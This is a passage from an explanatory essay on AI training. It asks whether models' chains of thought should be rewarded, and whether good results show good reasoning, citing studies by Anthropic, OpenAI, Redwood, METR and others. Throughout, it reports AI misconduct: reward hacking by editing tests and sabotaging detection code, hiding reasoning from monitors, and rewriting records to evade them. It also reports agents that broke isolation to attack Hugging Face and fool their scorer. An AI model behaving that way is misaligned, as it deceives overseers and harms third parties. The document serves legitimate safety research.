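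In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people held accountable think more self-critically when they do not know their audience's views, but tend to shift toward those views when they do. An AI system in training gets scores from the same grader over thousands of runs, so its behaviour can adapt closely to that grader's preferences even if nobody states them.

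## The case for leaving written reasoning unrewarded

If a grader reads a model's chain of thought, the model may adapt its written reasoning to the grader's preferences, just as it adapts its answers. Supporters of the fourth view therefore keep the chain of thought out of the reward so that people and other models can use it as evidence. They may still score answers and actions by any of the methods described so far.

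### Evidence and target

Models often write out plans that are hard to recognise from their actions alone. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o look for two common kinds of reward hacking in the coding runs of a more capable model. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cases when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs. Written reasoning has to be interpreted carefully, because it may not reflect the real cause of an action. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository in 2026, it repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was not in one.

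If a developer penalises plans to cheat in the chain of thought, the coding agent from earlier sections could learn to cheat without writing its plans down. Suppose the group consists of run A, which fixes the bug, run D, which fails, and two versions of run B. Both versions make the same edits to the tests, but the agent writes down its plan to do so in only one of them. If only the outcome counts, both versions of B get the same reward, +0.58 after standardising. Now suppose the developer subtracts 1 whenever a judge finds a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. The silent version of B rises to +1, level with A, and the candid version falls to −1, level with D. Training then makes candid cheating rarer and silent cheating more common. If the agent had never cheated silently, the same penalty would have reduced cheating as intended. A developer who reads only the reasoning can't tell these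 two results apart, because the admissions disappear in both cases.

Baker and colleagues found that rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfies a monitor can help at first, but that after too much of this training the model still misbehaves and its reasoning no longer reveals it. They concluded that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax", to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought.

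Developers still have several reasons to reward or penalize written reasoning. A company that shows users the reasoning needs it to comply with content policies, and shorter reasoning costs less to produce. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by another model instead, but they expect that cutting costs and improving capability will be harder without training on the reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unrewarded would rule out two rewards that DeepSeek used for R1, one for keeping the reasoning in a single language and one from a safety classifier that read the reasoning along with the answer.

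Even a developer who follows the policy may influence the reasoning slightly. If a monitor finds flaws in training tasks and the developer fixes them, the remaining flaws are the ones the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence that this pushes models toward undetectable hacks, but they could not rule it out.

### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Developers have struggled to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning runs. In some of those runs, this code included preference models. The error affected office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected Claude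 Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's stated policy was not to train against monitors that read the chain of thought. It acknowledged one other exception, in which filters that could read the reasoning had screened some of the example transcripts used for training. It did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. In one mildly reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did as well as before, so it was apparently not relying on a hidden code in the wording.

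*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent accident at the company. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning to the grader in less than 0.01% of the runs for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. Redwood argued that a few hours of checking would have revealed the larger error. An auditor who inspects what the grader receives in 100 random runs has a 99.98% chance of finding at least one exposed chain of thought if 8% of runs are affected, but only about a 1% chance if 0.01% are. For rare errors, Redwood suggests altering only the chain of thought in recorded runs and checking automatically whether the reward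 changes.

Redwood worried mainly about what the accidents implied for the future, when AI systems may do much of the development work and people will have less time to check it. It did not treat the accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, since the company relied little on the chain of thought in its case that the models were safe.

The problem was more widespread than the April report suggested. *Anthropic Risk Report*, from the newsletter thezvi (2026), quotes estimates for six models from Anthropic's August report.

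| Model | Runs with exposed reasoning used in training |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic wrote that it had believed it had removed almost all the sources of exposure, but then found more. According to thezvi, the company thought the exposure had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic did not find that the model's reasoning had become a less faithful account of how it reached its answers.

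### OpenAI's accidental grading

In its post on Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, used it to check past training, and found that AI graders had been able to read the reasoning of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of runs.

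OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood, which responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had looked for damage in three ways. First, it compared the affected graders with versions that could not read the chain of thought. They agreed about as often as two versions without access whose prompts differed slightly. Second, it tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training and found it fairly constant. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score. Third, it cited experiments in which researchers had graded the chain of thought and looked for changes in it. All but one of these experiments had put more runs under pressure than the training of any affected model, and the properties they examined, such as how confident the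 reasoning sounded, did not change substantially.

The monitorability score came from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced a set of evaluations and used them to study how monitorability changes with longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and the scale of a model's initial training.

### What OpenAI's tests could miss

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying the models. The tests make it unlikely that giving graders access to the reasoning had a large, easily measured effect, but they could miss a small one. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ. If access changed 1% of verdicts, the comparison would be too noisy to show it.

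A small effect could matter because the training was so large. Redwood estimates the amount of pressure on the reasoning with a rule of thumb:

$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx N\times\frac{\sigma_{\text{CoT}}}{\sigma_{R}}$$

Here N is the number of runs, σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward, and σ_CoT is the standard deviation of the part of the reward based on the chain of thought. The result is the number of runs scored only on the chain of thought that would have the same effect on the reasoning. With a ratio of one in 10,000, a million runs would affect the reasoning as much as 100 runs scored only on it. Redwood asked for this ratio, which OpenAI had not published. The rule assumes that many small updates add up, and the reviewer knew of no strong evidence against that assumption.

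Redwood also described a scenario consistent with all of OpenAI's evidence. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the graded runs, and the grader marks down only those runs. The model learns to stop mentioning it, but nothing else about its reasoning changes, so the monitorability score stays the same. This would involve about 1.5 runs in every 100,000. The review gives the figure as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high, but its conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If training used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guessed, the corrected share is still 150 million tokens. Redwood thought even a small fraction of OpenAI's training might exceed the amount used in almost any published experiment on how fast monitorability declines. OpenAI's own experiments were large enough to address part of this objection, but they tested other properties of the reasoning, and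 rare admissions might disappear sooner.

The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model planned it. But OpenAI would lose an early sign that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on the model's outputs could inherit the habit of omitting such admissions. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood found the evidence reasonable for a reader who trusts OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes the company reports selectively.

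### When only the output earns reward

A developer could prevent all these accidents and still change the reasoning. In the training rule from the first section, one reward adjusts the probability of every token in a run, including those in the chain of thought. Even if the grader reads only the answer, the model becomes more likely to write whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer. Habits that training builds in the output can also spread to the reasoning, since the same model writes both. Jacob Drori and colleagues made this point in a 2025 paper on how output supervision can obscure the chain of thought.

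Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when the reward for the output is wrong. They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the stated task and one with a reward that favoured something else. Neither reward depended on the chain of thought. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured whichever came from a Gemini model. In the third, the model wrote programs, and the faulty reward required them to pass some but not all of the tests.

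The experiments used three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and repeated each training three times. Averaged over the tasks, models trained with the faulty reward did what it favoured in 87% of runs, compared with 5% for models trained with the correct one. Another AI model read the prompt, the intended task and the chain of thought, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing a different aim. It flagged only 18% of the runs in which the trained model exploited the faulty reward.

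One measure of a monitor multiplies the share of runs it flags from the model trained with a faulty reward by the share it leaves unflagged from the correctly trained model. A monitor that flagged half of all runs at random would score 0.25.

| Task | Exploited the faulty reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Comparing responses | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
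| Programming | 59% to 67% | 0.01 to 0.26 |

On the first task, models wrote answers up to three times the length limit after reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. On the programming task, the score varied widely between repetitions. When the reasoning included a draft of the program, the monitor could check it for errors, but in some repetitions the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only when the text contained evidence of a problem. It raised the average score by 0.12 over a weaker one but caught no more cases in the comparison task.

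The effect also appeared without a conflict between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and trained the models again, the average score on that task fell from 0.32 to 0.23. One model's score rose because its reasoning listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long answer.

Although the title refers to degradation, the experiments mainly show monitorability staying low as the models learn to exploit the reward, rather than falling from a high level. The exploits were also simple. A model can write a long answer or prefer Gemini without planning, whereas a complicated deception might require reasoning that a monitor could read. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that reasoning is informative just because it was unrewarded. Redwood's reviewer reached a similar view from the cases of accidental grading, and thought it plausible that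 spillover from rewarded outputs, or training on earlier models' outputs, had affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of grading had.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that still scores only the output. After a first round of training, they showed another model examples of outputs with high and low rewards and asked it to describe what seemed to earn a high reward. It wrote eight descriptions, and they kept the one that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then trained the original model again, including the description in the prompt for half of the runs. The updates treated those runs as responses to the prompt without the description, so the model learned to mention what earns a high reward without being told.

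With this method, the monitor flagged 85% of the runs that exploited the reward, and the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The models still exploited the reward in 79% of runs. The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the comparison task. The method therefore helps people find a faulty reward but doesn't correct it.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

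If reasoning does not stay informative when left unrewarded, a developer might train the model to keep it informative. Two papers from October 2026 propose ways to do this without rewarding reasoning for looking good.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for making the output predictable. The model writes n runs on the same prompt. Let p_ik be the probability that the model assigns to the output of run i when that output follows the chain of thought from run k. The reward for run i is

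$$r_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\tfrac{1}{n}\,(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\dots+p_{in})}$$

where L_i is the number of tokens in the output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning in all n runs. Suppose the output is a single token with probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning had been so bland that the output was equally likely after all four, the reward would have been zero.

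No judge reads the written reasoning, so polite or careful wording is not rewarded in itself. If the coding agent plainly states that it will alter the tests, that statement can score as well as a careful diagnosis of the bug, because both make the edits that follow easier to predict, whereas a grader who rewards good reasoning would penalise the statement.

The model could also make its outputs predictable by developing a private code. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how far training can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. They also stop rewarding further improvement in the most informative quarter of runs, so that training concentrates on the rest.

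They tested the method on a model that they had deliberately trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding its failures from a monitor.

| | Before | Reward without the limit | Reward with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Runs with correct programs | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating runs flagged | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other runs flagged by mistake | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

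With the limit, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. But undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all runs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. Anwar and colleagues explain that the method can either expose a strategy or replace it with another that the model has already learned, and that the reward is not designed to favor either outcome.

Their other tests also gave positive results. In one, a customer-support model had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and hide its reasons. The method reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of runs involving a defect, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. In another, training for brevity had made a model's reasoning less complete. The method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.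 It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models that nobody had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues caution that these are controlled examples, and that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to hide its reasoning selectively.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, object that a reward for predictability may encourage details irrelevant to what a monitor needs to know. They reward the model for admitting to a specific influence. Their prompts add something to an ordinary task, such as a suggested answer, a missing fact or an incentive to lie, and specify the answer that the addition favours. An AI grader reads only the final answer and decides whether it is the favoured one. In a separate call, the same grader reads only the chain of thought and decides whether the model cites the added influence and commits to the favoured answer.

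| | Reasoning cites the influence and commits | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the favoured answer | +4 | −2 |
| Gives another answer | −2 | 0 |

A model that gives the favoured answer scores six points more if it admits why, even when that answer is a lie. A lie scores +4 with the admission and −2 without it, while an honest answer normally scores 0. If the grader recognises the admission with probability z, an openly explained lie scores 6z − 2 on average, which is more than an honest answer whenever z exceeds one third. Used alone, this reward could therefore teach a model to give in to pressure openly, so a developer would have to combine it with something that rewards honest answers.

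Fu and colleagues also tried two methods that used a copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher received private guidance to explain how the added influence affected its decision. In the first method, the model learned from the teacher's responses without seeing the guidance. In the second, the model wrote its own responses and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities.

One prompt described an app marketed as private that collected users' data, and included a warning to a product manager that omitting privacy from the advertising might hurt their chances of promotion. Before training, a model wrote that it must reject the deception but still recommended advertising privacy. After training by any of the three methods, it made the same recommendation but connected it to the pressure for downloads or promotion. Three monitors detected the influence of that pressure in one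 of 12 readings of the original reasoning, and in all 12 readings for each trained version.

Measuring such gains is difficult because a model may give the favoured answer even without the added influence. Suppose it does so in 80% of runs with the influence and 20% without it, and the monitor flags 60% of the favoured answers in the first group. Fu and colleagues prove that the monitor's detection rate for answers that the influence actually caused satisfies

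$$\max\left(0,\frac{t+R-1}{R}\right)\le r_c\le\min\left(1,\frac{t}{R}\right),\qquad R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of favoured answers with and without the influence, and t is the share that the monitor flags. In the example, R is 0.75, so the true detection rate is between 0.47 and 0.80. Researchers had commonly reported only the upper figure.

A score based on the upper figure rose in all 27 combinations of three models, three training methods and three monitors, and a score based on the lower figure rose in 26. The gains varied greatly. With one monitor, the first score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 after reinforcement learning, but some gains for another model were below one point. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the trained models would still disclose an influence when told to hide it, and they do not claim that the reasoning had become a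 more faithful account of how the models decide.

### Developers' policies in 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. The company also promised to report how well its models can control their reasoning, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It later found that it had accidentally graded that model's reasoning. In tests, OpenAI asked 13 models from several developers to change how they reasoned, for example by writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. They complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. OpenAI takes this as a sign that current models would struggle to hide their reasoning deliberately,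 but it cautions that training directly on the chain of thought could still make it less informative.

Anthropic keeps its monitors out of the reward but acts on what they find. If a monitor reveals a problem, Anthropic looks for the cause, builds a separate test that reproduces it, and trains on a third set of examples. It holds back the original monitors to check whether the repair worked. Anthropic also tested the monitoring by having Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacking to make them harder to detect. With one attempt, the model never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe warning. With access to the monitor's reasoning and up to 50 attempts, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considers the latter test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitors. Accidental exposure remains a concern, and Anthropic's new controls aim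 to reduce it to below 0.1% of runs, according to the investment site Webull.

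## Whether good results show good reasoning

On some tasks, good results almost always come from good reasoning, but on others they are a poor sign of it. If the link were reliable everywhere, developers could reward results alone, because training would make good reasoning more common along with good results.

### Sosa's archer

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the philosopher Ernest Sosa uses an archer to separate success from skill. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the archer's skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back onto the target. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it would have missed without the second gust. Sosa uses this distinction to explain knowledge, whose basic form he takes to be belief that is true because of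 the believer's competence.

Run A, in which the coding agent fixes the bug, is like a shot that hits the target because of the archer's skill. Run C, in which sound work fails because of an unrelated fault, is like a skilful shot that misses. In run B the agent alters the tests, which is more like moving the target to where the arrow landed.

A run can also resemble the shot with two gusts. Suppose the agent finds a real bug and repairs it well, but the tests were failing only because the database server was down, and the server comes back just before the verifier runs. The run would score high on both outcome and manner, so it would look like run A even on a score that combines them. Someone would have to run the tests on the unrepaired program with the server running to discover that the repair made no difference to the test results.

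Luck tends to average out over many training runs, but training reinforces a faulty method that regularly succeeds. Whether good results show good reasoning therefore depends on how many of the successful runs succeeded through sound reasoning.

### Answers and proofs

By early 2025, the best models matched top human competitors in mathematics contests that ask only for a number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times. Judges who had reached at least the final stage of selection for a national olympiad team marked each proof out of seven. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Three others scored between 8.0 and 10.3, and the remaining seven scored 2.0 or less.

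The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Training on final answers might encourage some of their mistakes. They often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which can produce the right number but does not prove the claim. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of a problem, then gave just 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training that expects a single boxed answer, though they did not test that explanation.

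Olympiad proofs are also harder than the contests in which these models had done well, so a low proof score doesn't show that their right answers elsewhere rested on bad reasoning. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They collected solutions that reached the right numerical answer and had human judges decide whether the reasoning was a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, an OpenAI model, had similar scores on answers alone. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Uesato and colleagues had found a similar gap in school mathematics. The newer result also shows that two models can be about equally good at finding answers but differ greatly in how often they justify them.

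Proof scores have since risen quickly. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the models tested by *MathArena* (2025), a project that evaluates models on new competitions, scored below 40%. But an experimental Google DeepMind system earned 35 of the 42 points there, enough for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the olympiad's president as saying that graders found the system's solutions clear and precise. Google had given the system a collection of high-quality solutions and used training methods that could draw on more theorem-proving data. DeepSeek also moved toward rewarding proofs, with DeepSeekMath-V2. In March 2026, Doroshenko reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.4 had scored 95.24% on MathArena's test from the 2026 USA olympiad, the equivalent of 40 out of 42 points.

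The low scores of 2025 therefore no longer describe the best models. Because the newer scores measure proofs directly, they show that models can write good proofs, but not how often a right answer has a good proof behind it. They also depend on the grader. Two of the three AI graders that Petrov and colleagues tried consistently scored the proofs too high, sometimes by a factor of more than 20. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that AI judges of university-level proofs were still too lenient, giving credit for coherent mathematics that had nothing to do with the problem.

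### Why the number of possible answers matters

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared mathematics with a task that has only two possible answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. In the other task, a model read two responses to a prompt, wrote a critique of them and named the better one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26.10% of the time. The figure was 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a model with seven billion parameters.

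In one example, a model compared two accounts of the French Revolution. It wrote that both were factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The first was better, but according to the human annotator this was because the second contained historical errors.

These percentages depend on how the researchers defined a flawed critique. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's critique with one written by a person, and counted the model's critique as flawed if the two did not match closely enough. A model could lose credit for making a good point that the person had left out. One version of the comparison used only each critique's main points, and it agreed with human labels 92% of the time in a check on 49 critiques.

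A short calculation shows why having two possible answers makes such a difference. Let s be the share of runs with sound reasoning, and let g be the chance that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the share of right answers that rest on sound reasoning is

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{right})=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

If unsound reasoning amounts to a blind guess among k answers, g, its chance of reaching the right answer, is 1/k. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so k is 1,000.

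| Possible answers | Half of runs sound | One run in ten sound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

A right answer is strong evidence of sound reasoning when there are 1,000 possible answers, even if the model rarely reasons well. When there are only two, most right answers can be guesses, especially if the task is hard for the model. The results for pairs of responses roughly fit this account. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better response about 82% of the time. If it had judged soundly in 64% of cases and guessed at random in the rest, 22% of its right verdicts would have been lucky, not far below the measured 26.10%.

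The number of possible answers determines g only when the model guesses blindly, though. A model that extends a pattern from small cases may be right far more often. If its shortcut works 40% of the time and half of its runs are sound, only 71% of its right answers rest on sound reasoning, however many answers were possible. Such shortcuts may explain some of the right answers o3 gave without proofs. The two studies may also have counted different things as unsound, because the human judges required a complete proof, whereas an AI model assessed the mathematical reasoning in Wang and colleagues' study.

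Developers often remove multiple-choice questions from training data or rewrite them so the model must supply the answer. They can't do this when the task is to compare two responses, and models that make these comparisons often supply the reward for training other models. Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for a critique that matched a person's, but only when the verdict was right. For a seven-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it reports. Giving the bonus even for wrong verdicts resulted in an average of 62.8%.

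### When cheating counts as success

A programming task has far more possible answers than a mathematics contest problem, so a blind guess almost never passes the tests. But an agent that can alter the tests or find the expected output may pass nearly every time by doing so. If it does, g in the formula is close to 1, and a passing result is almost no evidence of how the agent got it.

Cheating can have a very large effect on measurements of a model's ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. It counted as cheating any run that exploited a bug in the test environment or used a disallowed strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that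 gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A verifier that checked only the result would count the cheating runs as successes. This gives an estimate more than 20 times as long as the one from METR's standard method, which counts them as failures. The standard method may underestimate the model, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data on several long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and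 the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also cautioned that cheating rates can depend on the wording of the prompts and instructions.

METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR warned that if developers see much less misbehavior in later models, they may not know whether it has become less common or the models have become better at hiding it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, but says it changed no conclusions as a result.

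### What models learn from cheating

Rewarding a model for cheating can also change its behaviour on other tasks. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected, and at about the same time began to do worse on unrelated tests of its behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and sometimes reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

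Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the misbehaviour mostly did not spread. So what a model learns from a rewarded cheat seems to depend on whether the cheat counts as misconduct in its context, and a score for the result doesn't record that. Because the researchers had taught the model about the cheats in advance, the study is weaker evidence of how often models would discover them unaided.

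Removing every cheating run from the training data does not always prevent a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) generated solutions to programming tasks with a prompt that encouraged cheating. They kept only the solutions that did not cheat and trained the model on them without the prompt. After training, the model cheated more often than before. The reasoning that led to the solutions they kept contained more discussion of cheating than usual, and training made that reasoning more common.

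The prompt made the situation artificial, but a similar effect could occur in ordinary outcome-based training, because a reward for the result also reinforces the reasoning that preceded it. If an agent considers altering the tests, decides against it and then fixes the bug, a reward for passing reinforces both fixing the bug and the habit of considering cheating, even if the results are verified perfectly.

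### Reward-seeking

A model can also do exactly what its developers want, but only because it expects a reward. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and related risks, call this reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what it does.

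Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking even if it never considers its score. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it believes that good behaviour earns the reward.

Asking a model about its motives, or reading its chain of thought, is an unreliable way to measure this. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs instead. They trained two copies of the same model on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain feature of programming style, such as a compact form of loop, while the developer's leaders prefer the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

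$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here rate_f is the share of a copy's programs that use feature f instead of its opposite. The first bracket describes the copy that believes the grader (G) wants f and the developer (D) does not, and the second describes the other copy. If the first copy uses the compact loop in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference.

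Giving the grader and the developer conflicting preferences rules out some innocent explanations. If the documents described only the grader's preference, the model might use the compact loop because it inferred that users wanted it too, or just because it had read so much about it.

The researchers applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader grew over the run. The gaps stayed fairly small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer's leaders, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. Whether it kept the promise also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader late in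 training than early on.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The gap changed far less in a second model with a weaker tendency to reward hack. The o3 results come from unfinished versions of one model, so they do not show how reward-seeking the released model was.

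Good conduct and good results are both weaker evidence of good reasoning when a model seeks reward. A judge who reads the full record of a run may see sound work and a kept promise, but the same model might break the promise if it predicted that the grader would reward only finishing the task.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large number of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records that included the agents' chains of thought.

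Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They soon found a way to produce the answers the tests called for without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

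The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 wanted the scorer's source code, information about the scorer or direct access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but such doubts rarely limited what they did. One agent declined to join because it considered the activity malicious.

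These motives look like reward-seeking, because the agents adapted their plans to what they believed the scorer would reward. But some also gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others, so individual reward does not explain everything. The agents' main target was the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried to alter the records of their own work.

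These agents believed a scorer would examine their conduct, but they still did not act honestly. Honest work could not pass the impossible tasks, so the only way to pass was to make dishonest work look legitimate. A gated score creates the same incentive on such tasks if the agent thinks it can fool the judge and the penalty for being caught is small.

### Which tasks allow the inference

Good results are the safest evidence of good reasoning in formal proofs, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if its steps follow. They are also strong evidence in numerical problems with many possible answers and few shortcuts, as the results on MATH-500 suggest. The evidence is weaker on harder problems, where the model reasons soundly less often and a larger share of its correct answers can come from shortcuts. Good results on yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice tests or comparisons of two responses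 give little evidence about reasoning unless someone also examines the reasons.

An agent's success is better evidence of good reasoning when the developer has made it harder to cheat. Passing hidden tests that the agent cannot read or change is more informative than passing tests it can edit. If a training task is impossible, any success on it must come from cheating or a scoring error.

At best, a good result is evidence only that the reasoning was good enough for that task. A model that solves a problem for the reward can write the same valid proof as one that would have solved it without being graded. Both proofs would earn the same score, so telling the models apart requires an experiment that changes what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues' did.

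## How judgements of manner are checked

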